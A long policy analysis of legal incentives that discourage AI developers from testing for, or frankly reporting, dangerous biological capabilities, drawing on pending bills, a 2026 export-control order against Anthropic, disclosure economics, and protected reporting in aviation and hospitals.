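An accurate report can also expose a developer to penalties. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and allows the same $1 million fine if they don't. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will not use a model that substantially helps novices until new safeguards are in place, then discovers that a model its staff have used for weeks gives that kind of help. If staff kept using the model after the discovery, an accurate summary would be evidence that the company had broken its framework. The company could reduce this risk by describing the result as just short of the threshold, or by publishing a vaguer threshold in the first place.

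The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, with a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, and it would let more officials enforce it. State attorneys general who opted in to receive the confidential reports could sue for the fine and ask a court to order the developer to comply with the bill's reporting and framework rules. If the framework barred internal use of a model, such an order could in effect stop that use.

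Developers would have some protection against duplicate suits. A state would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing, and a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause the state's. But the bill's limits on access to the reports apply only within the federal office. For state offices, the bill provides for secure transmission and leaves the details to regulations. It also preserves generally applicable state laws, so a state attorney general who learned from a confidential report that a model was dangerous might bring a consumer-protection case if the company had told customers it was safe. Most state attorneys general are elected, and a developer could reasonably expect some of them to take an interest in a report about biological weapons for that reason.

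### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose job includes reviewing every confidential report from a developer. A frank report could therefore reach the Secretary, who would decide whether to suspend or restrict the model.

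The process would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself would run, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the developer could see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. A provisional order would last no more than 45 days, and during that time the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds.

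To keep the restriction in place for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding of fact. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model out of use for 135 days. The penalty for violating either order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

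The power to issue an emergency order depends heavily on the word "imminent", which the bill defines loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary would only have to find that the model posed such a risk today, not that anyone was planning an attack. A judge might well insist that "imminent" means more than this. Even so, a developer that wrote "this model poses a catastrophic risk" in a confidential report would have conceded much of the case for an emergency order, so its lawyers would have good reason to suggest milder wording.

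A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in about $27 million a day. If most of that depended on one model, suspending that model would cost the company far more than the $1 million a day it might owe for a misleading public report.

An order could also expose the finding. The Secretary would have to publish every final order with its factual basis and send Congress a copy of any emergency order within three days. The bill allows, but doesn't require, the Secretary to redact trade secrets and dangerous details from the published version.

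Part of section 8 favors a developer that reports a solution along with the problem. An order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the imminent risk, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk was gone. A developer that had already tested a better filter could ask that the restriction last only until it installed the filter.

### Other proposed powers to block a model

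Anthropic has circulated a different plan in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under this plan, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The harm thresholds match California's. The larger difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model.

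*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's language on overriding state laws.

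Under Anthropic's draft, a developer would have less reason to fear writing a frank report, because no official could suspend a model based on the report alone. But even a high standard of proof may not remove the risk, because the department would need evidence to win in court, and the developer's own report might be the best evidence available of a biological capability.

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models judged unsafe and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, so the bill's standard can't yet be compared closely with the others. Their draft would also require developers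 to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A frank finding might support a decision to block the model and, depending on who could enforce the design duty, a claim that the developer had breached it.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses.

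### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force two AI models offline. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos model with added safeguards, including some against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the department ordered the company to get approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

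The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The concern was hacking rather than biology, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a confidential risk report from Anthropic prompted the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials had not objected.

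Anthropic's earlier disclosures may still have contributed to the order. The company had repeatedly said that the hacking abilities of Mythos-class models made them too dangerous to release to the public. It had also given officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. They suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the longer list damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out. But Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, so it is hard to tell how much its openness about Mythos contributed to the order.

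According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern behind the order. Anthropic argued that the bypass revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on export rules not designed for publicly available AI services.

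The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act might not have prevented the June order, since the department could have cited another national security ground.

By the end of June the department had lifted the controls. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. Anthropic must therefore report misuse to the same department that can take its models offline.

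Outside researchers found the bypass within days using ordinary access to the model, so Anthropic could not have avoided the June order by staying silent. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access, which suggests that the company's response mattered more than what it had disclosed. Biological findings are harder for outsiders to reproduce, because a laboratory uplift trial needs dozens of participants and can take weeks. Officials are therefore less likely to hear of a bad result from a competitor, and a developer that keeps its report vague has a better chance of avoiding an order.

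## When does a developer gain by testing less or saying less?

A developer can keep a damaging biological finding out of a government report by describing it vaguely, or by never running the test that would produce it. Economists have modeled both choices since the early 1980s, mostly for consumer products and financial reporting. They have paid less attention to secrecy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists have no account of confidentiality law as robust as their accounts of patents and copyright. The older models still help explain when a developer gains by being honest, but several of their assumptions don't hold for confidential reports about AI.

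### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may disclose everything even if no law requires it. Suppose buyers know that every seller has tested its product and can prove the result. The seller with the best result publishes it. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers did worse, so the best of those gains by publishing too, and this continues until only the seller with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and it depends on buyers being suspicious. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart makes one model look cheap to own over its lifetime, where a wary customer would ask what he had left off the chart.

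Unraveling breaks down when buyers can't tell whether a seller has checked the product. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors aren't sure the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

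An example shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose the risks of different models are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders know that half of all developers haven't tested. Developers that have tested will then publish only scores below about 59. Outsiders treat silence as a score of 59, even though the developers that tested and stayed silent average 79, because 71% of silent developers haven't tested. If only 10% of developers hadn't tested, the cutoff would rise to 76. In general, the cutoff is 100 / (1 + √u), where u is the untested share, so everyone publishes when u is zero. Officials who can find out which tests a company ran should therefore see more results, even if they can't demand them.

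In practice, unraveling is often partial. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research finding that sellers of better products tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, while sellers of worse ones often don't.

A government office reading a bland summary is in much the same position as Dye's investors. It can't tell whether the company only gave the model a multiple-choice quiz, or ran a laboratory trial and disliked the result. Legal risk gives the company another reason to stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which combines many of these models into one, allows the cost of disclosing to depend on what the firm has learned. That fits biological findings well, since the most alarming ones carry the most legal risk when put in a document that a plaintiff may later read.

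*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. The sender in its model also investigates in secret but has only a limited ability to misreport. The reader treats every claim as skeptically as possible and ends up learning everything the sender found. A safety official could try to read reports that way, but would need evidence as well as suspicion to impose a fine or restrict a model. A company that knows this loses little by being vague.

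### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law can require companies to disclose what they know, but a company that hasn't tested has little to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause, and whose customers buy less if they believe the product is riskier. When disclosure is voluntary in this model, a firm that tests will publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes the option to withhold, which makes testing less valuable to firms, so fewer of them test.

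A duty to disclose test results also weakens a firm's reason to test. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a silent firm of hiding something, so a firm that hasn't tested loses sales. If the law requires disclosure and firms obey, customers can take silence to mean that the firm has no results, so skipping tests hurts its sales less.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers all the information that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more but publish only the good news. That extra learning matters less for biological weapons, because officials mainly need the bad news. Bad news that a company keeps private can still be useful if it prompts the company to add a safeguard. The model leaves out that benefit, because its firms can't take extra care after they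 see a test result.

The same simplification limits how well the model applies to lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell find that negligence liability leaves their results unchanged, because firms in the model take the care that courts require and never lose a case. They find that strict liability, which makes a firm pay however careful it was, removes the difference between the two disclosure rules, because customers who expect full compensation no longer care about the risk. In a biological attack, however, most victims would be strangers rather than customers. A recorded finding could also help them prove negligence, and the model omits this reason for a developer to avoid testing.

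Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would do no harm if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. Existing rules control this only in part. US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not longer. A law that named a particular biological test would encourage developers to run only that test. *An Economy of AI Agents* draws a similar comparison with banks, which tend to game their regulators' stress tests.

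*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a formal case for compulsory testing of AI. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited group of users. The developer bears only part of the harm the system does and is more optimistic about the risks than the public, so it skips some trials that society would want. Taxing the developer for the harm doesn't fully solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to require a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. Because everyone in the model sees those results, the paper doesn't address how to get a frank account from a developer that has seen results officials have not.

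### Lighter penalties for companies that report themselves

Governments can also reward parties that report their own violations by lowering the penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's model (*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, 1994), a party reports only if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, a violator has a financial reason to confess only if the penalty for confessing, r, is at most $100,000. Halving the penalty would not be nearly enough. Setting r equal to the chance of getting caught times the full penalty (p × s) keeps the same deterrent, because a violator expects to pay the same amount either way, and it saves the government the cost of investigating people who confess. Kaplow and Shavell believe that real discounts are often too small.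 They also suggest that some people stay silent because they underestimate the penalty, don't realize they have broken a rule, or know that their violation would be unusually hard to detect. The last reason would apply to a developer whose worst result exists only in its own laboratory.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar safe harbor, which would reduce penalties or grant immunity for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Such a discount would help most when an accurate report reveals that a company has broken its own safety framework. It would help less with ordinary biological findings, which usually aren't violations, and it wouldn't reduce what the company might owe victims. Kaplow and Shavell's main model also assumes that people know what they have done, so it doesn't address companies that have avoided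 finding out.

Accurate reporting may also need its own reward. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models banks that share information about suspected money laundering. Telling the truth is each bank's best choice if the reward for accuracy exceeds the added costs of compliance and of revealing information. The model assumes that audits, subpoenas and defaults trigger investigations, whatever any single bank reports. An AI developer can't count on that, because its own report may start the investigation.

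*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) reports a simulation of 500 cases in which a company seeking certification declares how people will use its AI system. With no penalty for inaccuracy, the company told the truth in only 2.4% of cases, and the rate of approvals unsupported by actual use was 46%. A large penalty tied to the declaration's accuracy cut that rate to 0.2%, about the same as with honest declarations. But a regulator could use such a penalty only if it could check declarations against what actually happened. Officials can observe how customers use a product more easily than they can discover what a developer saw in a private test.

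### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer is considering a deep test, such as a laboratory uplift trial, that costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of producing a serious finding. Learning of such a finding early is worth $40 million to the company, because it can add a safeguard before release instead of withdrawing the model later. Legal risk aside, the test has an expected benefit of $8 million and costs $2 million, so the company runs it.

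Now let L be the legal exposure that a recorded finding adds, averaged over everything that might happen. A 1-in-50 chance of adding $1 billion to a court judgment, for instance, counts as $20 million. The test pays only if:

0.2 × ($40 million − L) > $2 million

This is true as long as L is below $30 million. If L is $35 million, the company loses $1 million on average by testing, so it does better not to test. But if an early warning would be worth $400 million to society as a whole, skipping the test gives up an expected benefit of $80 million to save $2 million.

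Suppose the company does test and gets a serious finding. Describing it frankly in the government filing adds $20 million in exposure. A vague description has a 10% chance of leading to punishment. If the punishment is a $1 million fine, vagueness costs an expected $100,000. If it is $2 million a day for 90 days, or $180 million, vagueness costs an expected $18 million, still $2 million less than being frank.

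A use protection that cut the exposure from a frank filing to $5 million would change the company's choice under the daily penalty, since $5 million is less than $18 million. It wouldn't change the choice under the $1 million fine, even if officials caught every vague report, because vagueness would then cost $1 million and frankness would still cost $5 million.

A company deciding whether to test will also consider the report it would have to write. Suppose the test log and internal memos add $15 million in legal exposure regardless of what the company files, and the protection covers only the filing.

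| Penalty for a vague filing | Is the filing protected? | Cheaper filing | Total added exposure | Expected gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | No | Vague | $15.1 million | $3.0 million |
| $1 million fine | Yes | Vague | $15.1 million | $3.0 million |
| $2 million a day for 90 days | No | Vague | $33 million | −$0.6 million |
| $2 million a day for 90 days | Yes | Frank | $20 million | $2.0 million |

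With the small fine, the company runs the test and tells the government little about it. The heavy penalty without protection is worse because the company stops testing, much as Polinsky and Shavell would predict. Officials get a frank report of a test only when the law combines the heavy penalty with protection. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the log and memos added $10 million instead of $15 million, the company would test in all four cases, but it would still be frank only under the heavy penalty with protection.

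The company also has options between a deep test and no test at all. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies how developers of medical AI can design the record on which their future liability depends. A frontier developer could similarly design its record by deliberately running an uplift trial with too few participants to produce a statistically significant result.

### Pressures the example leaves out

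A company that skips an obvious test may also be liable for skipping it. If that adds $1 million in expected legal costs, the company will tolerate up to $35 million in exposure from a finding instead of $30 million. That is enough to make testing worthwhile in the third row of the table. Product liability law has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, and Ramakrishnan argues that courts should add a similar doctrine to negligence law. If courts applied it to a model that coached an attacker, the company would gain less from having no records.

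Concern for reputation could favor either candor or concealment, because a company could lose customers and staff if it were caught hiding a biological danger or if its frank report leaked. Liability and marketing both favor selective disclosure, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests is one reason companies publish more about capabilities than about risks. A scientist who objects to a misleading report on grounds of conscience may also tell the authorities. In the example, a vague report becomes more expensive than a frank one, even without protection, once the chance of punishment under the daily penalty passes about 11%. But a company that expected its scientists to speak up would have even less reason to run the test.

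Competition can make a test much more expensive than its laboratory bill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. If the deep test delayed a release by a week at $1 million a day, its total cost would be $9 million, more than its $8 million benefit even with no legal risk. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition generally leads businesses that build on an AI model to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profits. That result concerns accidents that impose costs on the businesses themselves, and the paper's model doesn't cover disclosure.

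The damage from a biological attack could also exceed everything the developer owns. A developer gains less from preventing harm it couldn't pay for, so it has less reason to seek early knowledge of a danger than the size of the harm would suggest. It also has less to fear from a damaging document if the attack would bankrupt it anyway. When Guerreiro and colleagues cap what a developer can pay, charging it after the harm no longer produces the right amount of testing, but requiring testing and then approval still does. Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, also find that regulation can work better than liability for limiting extreme AI risks. A proposal in Lawfare would instead make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one of them could pay, giving them a reason to monitor one another.

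Liability can encourage testing as well as discourage it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies as spending more on checking their AI systems as their liability grows, with spending falling toward the minimum as liability nears zero. In the worked example, liability for the harm encourages testing because it is part of what makes early knowledge worth $40 million, while L, which comes from the use of the company's records as evidence, discourages it. Suppose $32 million of the $40 million is damages the company would avoid paying. A complete liability shield would reduce L to zero, but it would also cut the value of early knowledge to $8 million. A 20% chance of gaining $8 million is worth $1.6 million, so the company would not pay $2 million for the test. A use protection reduces L but leaves the company liable for the harm, so it preserves more of the incentive to test.

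## Do people report more when reports cannot be used against them?

In the worked example, protecting the filing produced a frank report only when the company also faced a heavy penalty for vagueness. Real companies may not calculate their risks so exactly, but aviation and medicine have decades of experience with protected reporting. American pilots report their own mistakes in large numbers under a system that limits how the government can punish them. American hospitals have a legal privilege that is stronger as written, but they trust it less than pilots trust their protection.

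### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding a clearance from air traffic control. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had a similar incident, but news of it did not spread outside the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program the following spring to spread such warnings more widely. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognized that this would make people reluctant to trust the program, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, to receive and analyze the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System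 (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes the event on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved and eventually destroys the original report. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can fix it. NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

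FAA regulations forbid the agency to use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone for a violation. A pilot also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way, for instance from a controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
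- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed a report with NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed in time. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it, so filing works like free insurance. Reducing the penalty to zero is an extreme version of the discount in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

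Reports of accidents and crimes get neither confidentiality nor a waiver. NASA asks people not to send them and forwards any it receives, with names attached, to the FAA and either the National Transportation Safety Board (for accidents) or the Justice Department (for crimes).

### What two million reports prove

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports in total and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, some of which led to corrected charts or clearer runway markings.

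People in aviation trust the system enough to use it. But the total does not show how many of them would have reported without protection, because NASA has never run the system without it. Other things also affect the number of reports. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet but the rules on punishment stayed the same. Online forms have made filing easier, and NASA now also receives reports electronically from airlines' own programs. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so a rise in reports could mean more candor or more mistakes. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample.

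Denmark provides a better before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report certain incidents, promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and made it an offense not to report. Nørbjerg (2003) found that controllers at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, filed 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Most of the new reports concerned lesser events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50 a year. Denmark introduced the duty, the protection and the penalty for not reporting together, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered most. A similar combination produced a frank report in the worked example.

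Pilots are much less open when honesty could end their careers. The opinion article *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why* (Darragh, 2026) argues that the licensing system has taught pilots to hide health problems from the doctors who certify them as fit to fly. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots and found that about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire because they feared losing their medical certificate. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so the true share could be lower. In September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed two bills to change how the FAA handles mental health and medication.

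### Protection for airlines' own programs

Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report problems to their employer. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union decides how to respond. The FAA generally takes no legal enforcement action over the reports the committee accepts, but it sees them, so someone could potentially get them from the agency through a records request.

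Part 193, a regulation that the FAA adopted in 2001, lets the agency promise not to disclose information that it receives voluntarily (FAA, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, 2001). The FAA must first find, among other things, that the information concerns safety or security and that disclosure would discourage people from providing it (eCFR, *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*). In 2002 the FAA proposed extending this protection to ASAP reports, and it did so in 2003. In October 2026 it issued another order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share (Ryan, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, 2026).

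AviationPros' *More Protection?* points out that Part 193 does not stop a court from ordering the FAA to release information. It gives even less protection to the airline's own copy of that information. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people, the victims' families asked for the airline's ASAP reports. A federal court ordered Comair to produce them in 2008. The court reasoned, much as the Supreme Court had in *St. Regis*, that Congress had restricted disclosure by the FAA but had not created a privilege for airlines.

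Airline employees kept filing ASAP reports after the ruling. They probably worry most about punishment by the FAA or their employer, and ASAP still protects them from much of that. If a report helps a plaintiff win a lawsuit, the airline or its insurer normally pays the damages. An AI developer, by contrast, both writes the report and pays the damages.

The FAA also has a program for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure without first making Southwest fix the problem, and the airline kept carrying passengers on some of the planes for days before inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually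 paid $7.5 million.

### The privilege for hospitals

Congress gave hospitals stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can work with a patient safety organization, an outside body that analyzes errors and suggests improvements. Regulators and health insurers can't serve as one. Analysis that the hospital prepares for and sends to the organization becomes "patient safety work product", which litigants generally can't obtain through discovery or a subpoena. The protection doesn't cover medical records or other original patient information. A patient who sues can use a chart recording the wrong dose, but usually not the hospital's analysis of why a nurse gave it.

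Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege goes. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let a state regulator obtain Walgreens' reports of errors by three pharmacists. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that the privilege did not cover an incident report that state law required a hospital to create. Florida's Supreme Court also denied the privilege in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), even though the hospital had placed the reports in its patient safety system. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents, and the court held that the federal act did not override that right.

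The Kentucky and Florida rulings show a problem with copying this privilege for AI. Congress designed the privilege for voluntary analysis, and both courts refused to extend it to records that the law already required. Most of the AI filings considered here are compulsory, so a legislature would have to state clearly that the privilege covers them.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that some hospitals avoid patient safety organizations altogether because they fear that courts won't uphold the privilege. In an earlier study, more than half of acute care hospitals worked with one of these organizations, and about a quarter of those found the legal uncertainty challenging.

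Hospitals are also reluctant to let these organizations pass reports to a national database. Some fear that the department will punish them for what they disclose, although a contractor removes identifying details before any federal agency sees the data. In 2022, only three of the 44 organizations that worked with hospitals contributed. They sent 200,110 reports, while one organization told the auditors it collects 500,000 a year. Organizations also hold back reports because the database accepts only one data format, which many of them don't use, and because they get little useful analysis in return. The auditors based their account of hospitals' fears on interviews with just four hospitals, five patient safety organizations and a few experts and officials.

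Experts at one patient advocacy group told the auditors they worried that hospitals might report an event to a patient safety organization mainly to keep it from the patient's family. The auditors did not establish whether this happens.

### How much harm do hospitals record?

Hospital audits can compare the events that staff recorded with the events that took place, which isn't possible with NASA's totals. The inspector general has made this comparison twice. Reviewers searched the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients for harm caused by medical care, including infections, bleeding and drug reactions. The auditors then asked each hospital whether its own systems had captured the events found there.

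| | 2012 audit | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events on which hospitals replied | 293 | 266 |
| Events that hospitals had captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |

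Even severe harm often went unrecorded. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that hospital staff reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. In the later audit, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They missed 49% of the events, and the auditors couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%.

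The first group of patients left hospital just before the department issued its final rules for patient safety organizations, and the second group left ten years later. But the privilege may have had little to do with the improvement. The 2025 audit counted more kinds of monitoring, and hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, which can catch harm that nobody volunteers to report.

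Fear of lawsuits was not among the main reasons hospitals gave for missing events. In 2012, administrators said staff had not recognized 62% of all events as reportable, often because they saw no error or considered the harm a normal side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The administrators were explaining why other people had not reported, and they might not have wanted to mention fear. In 2025, hospitals again said staff had not considered many of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* links much of the problem to narrow definitions.

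Legal duties to report did not solve the problem either. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later audit, 15 met federal or state criteria for compulsory reporting outside the hospital, but the hospitals reported only five of them (Maxwell, 2025, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals misunderstood the criteria, and others couldn't tell whether they had filed a report. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events. Maxwell's count leaves out reports to patient safety organizations because the 2005 act protects that information, which makes it harder for auditors to check how well the privilege works.

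AI developers could have the same problem with definitions. If a model helps novices with a laboratory step, one scientist might consider that a serious finding and another might consider it ordinary progress. Legal protection won't make a company report a result that nobody there thinks is reportable.

### Telling patients about mistakes

Some hospitals have tried being open with injured patients, the people most likely to sue them. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating injuries promptly, telling patients what it found, and offering an apology and compensation when its care had been at fault. It defended cases in which it believed the care had been reasonable.

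Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared malpractice claims before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospital system also resolved claims faster and spent less on compensation and legal costs. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan at the time, so the program may not have caused all of the improvement.

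A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and defense costs were better at some of the four, most other outcomes showed no significant change, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Being open with patients appears less expensive than many hospital lawyers feared. But these hospitals combined openness with payment, so the results don't show the effect of openness alone.

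Apology laws come closer to restricting only how a statement can be used. Most states have one, and it typically stops a patient from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice case. Some states also protect admissions of fault. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied an insurer's records covering 90% of American physicians in one specialty over eight years. They found that apology laws made little difference to claims against surgeons, but physicians who didn't regularly operate became more likely to be sued, and the average payment on claims against them rose. Ho and Liu (2011) had found faster settlements and lower payments in a different set of claims, especially for severe injuries.

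A patient can learn from a doctor's apology that a mistake happened. Apology laws keep the apology out of court, but the patient can then look for other evidence of the mistake, which may explain the increase in lawsuits. A confidential AI report is less likely to have this effect because it goes to officials, not potential plaintiffs. The studies measured claims and payments, not doctors' candor, so apology laws could have made doctors more honest without saving them money.

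### Would AI developers respond in the same way?

A biological capability finding, like the near misses reported to NASA, warns of harm that has not happened yet, but the two otherwise differ greatly. Most reports to NASA come from individuals describing small mistakes, and they are common enough for analysts to find patterns. If ten large AI developers each sent California a summary every quarter, the state would receive 40 a year. NASA receives more than that in an average working hour. With so few reports, officials would learn little from trends and would depend heavily on the candor of each report.

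Removing names would also be much harder. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing taxiway without revealing which pilot took the wrong turn. An official who reads that an AI model helps novices make a weapon needs to know which model, and only a few companies could have written the report.

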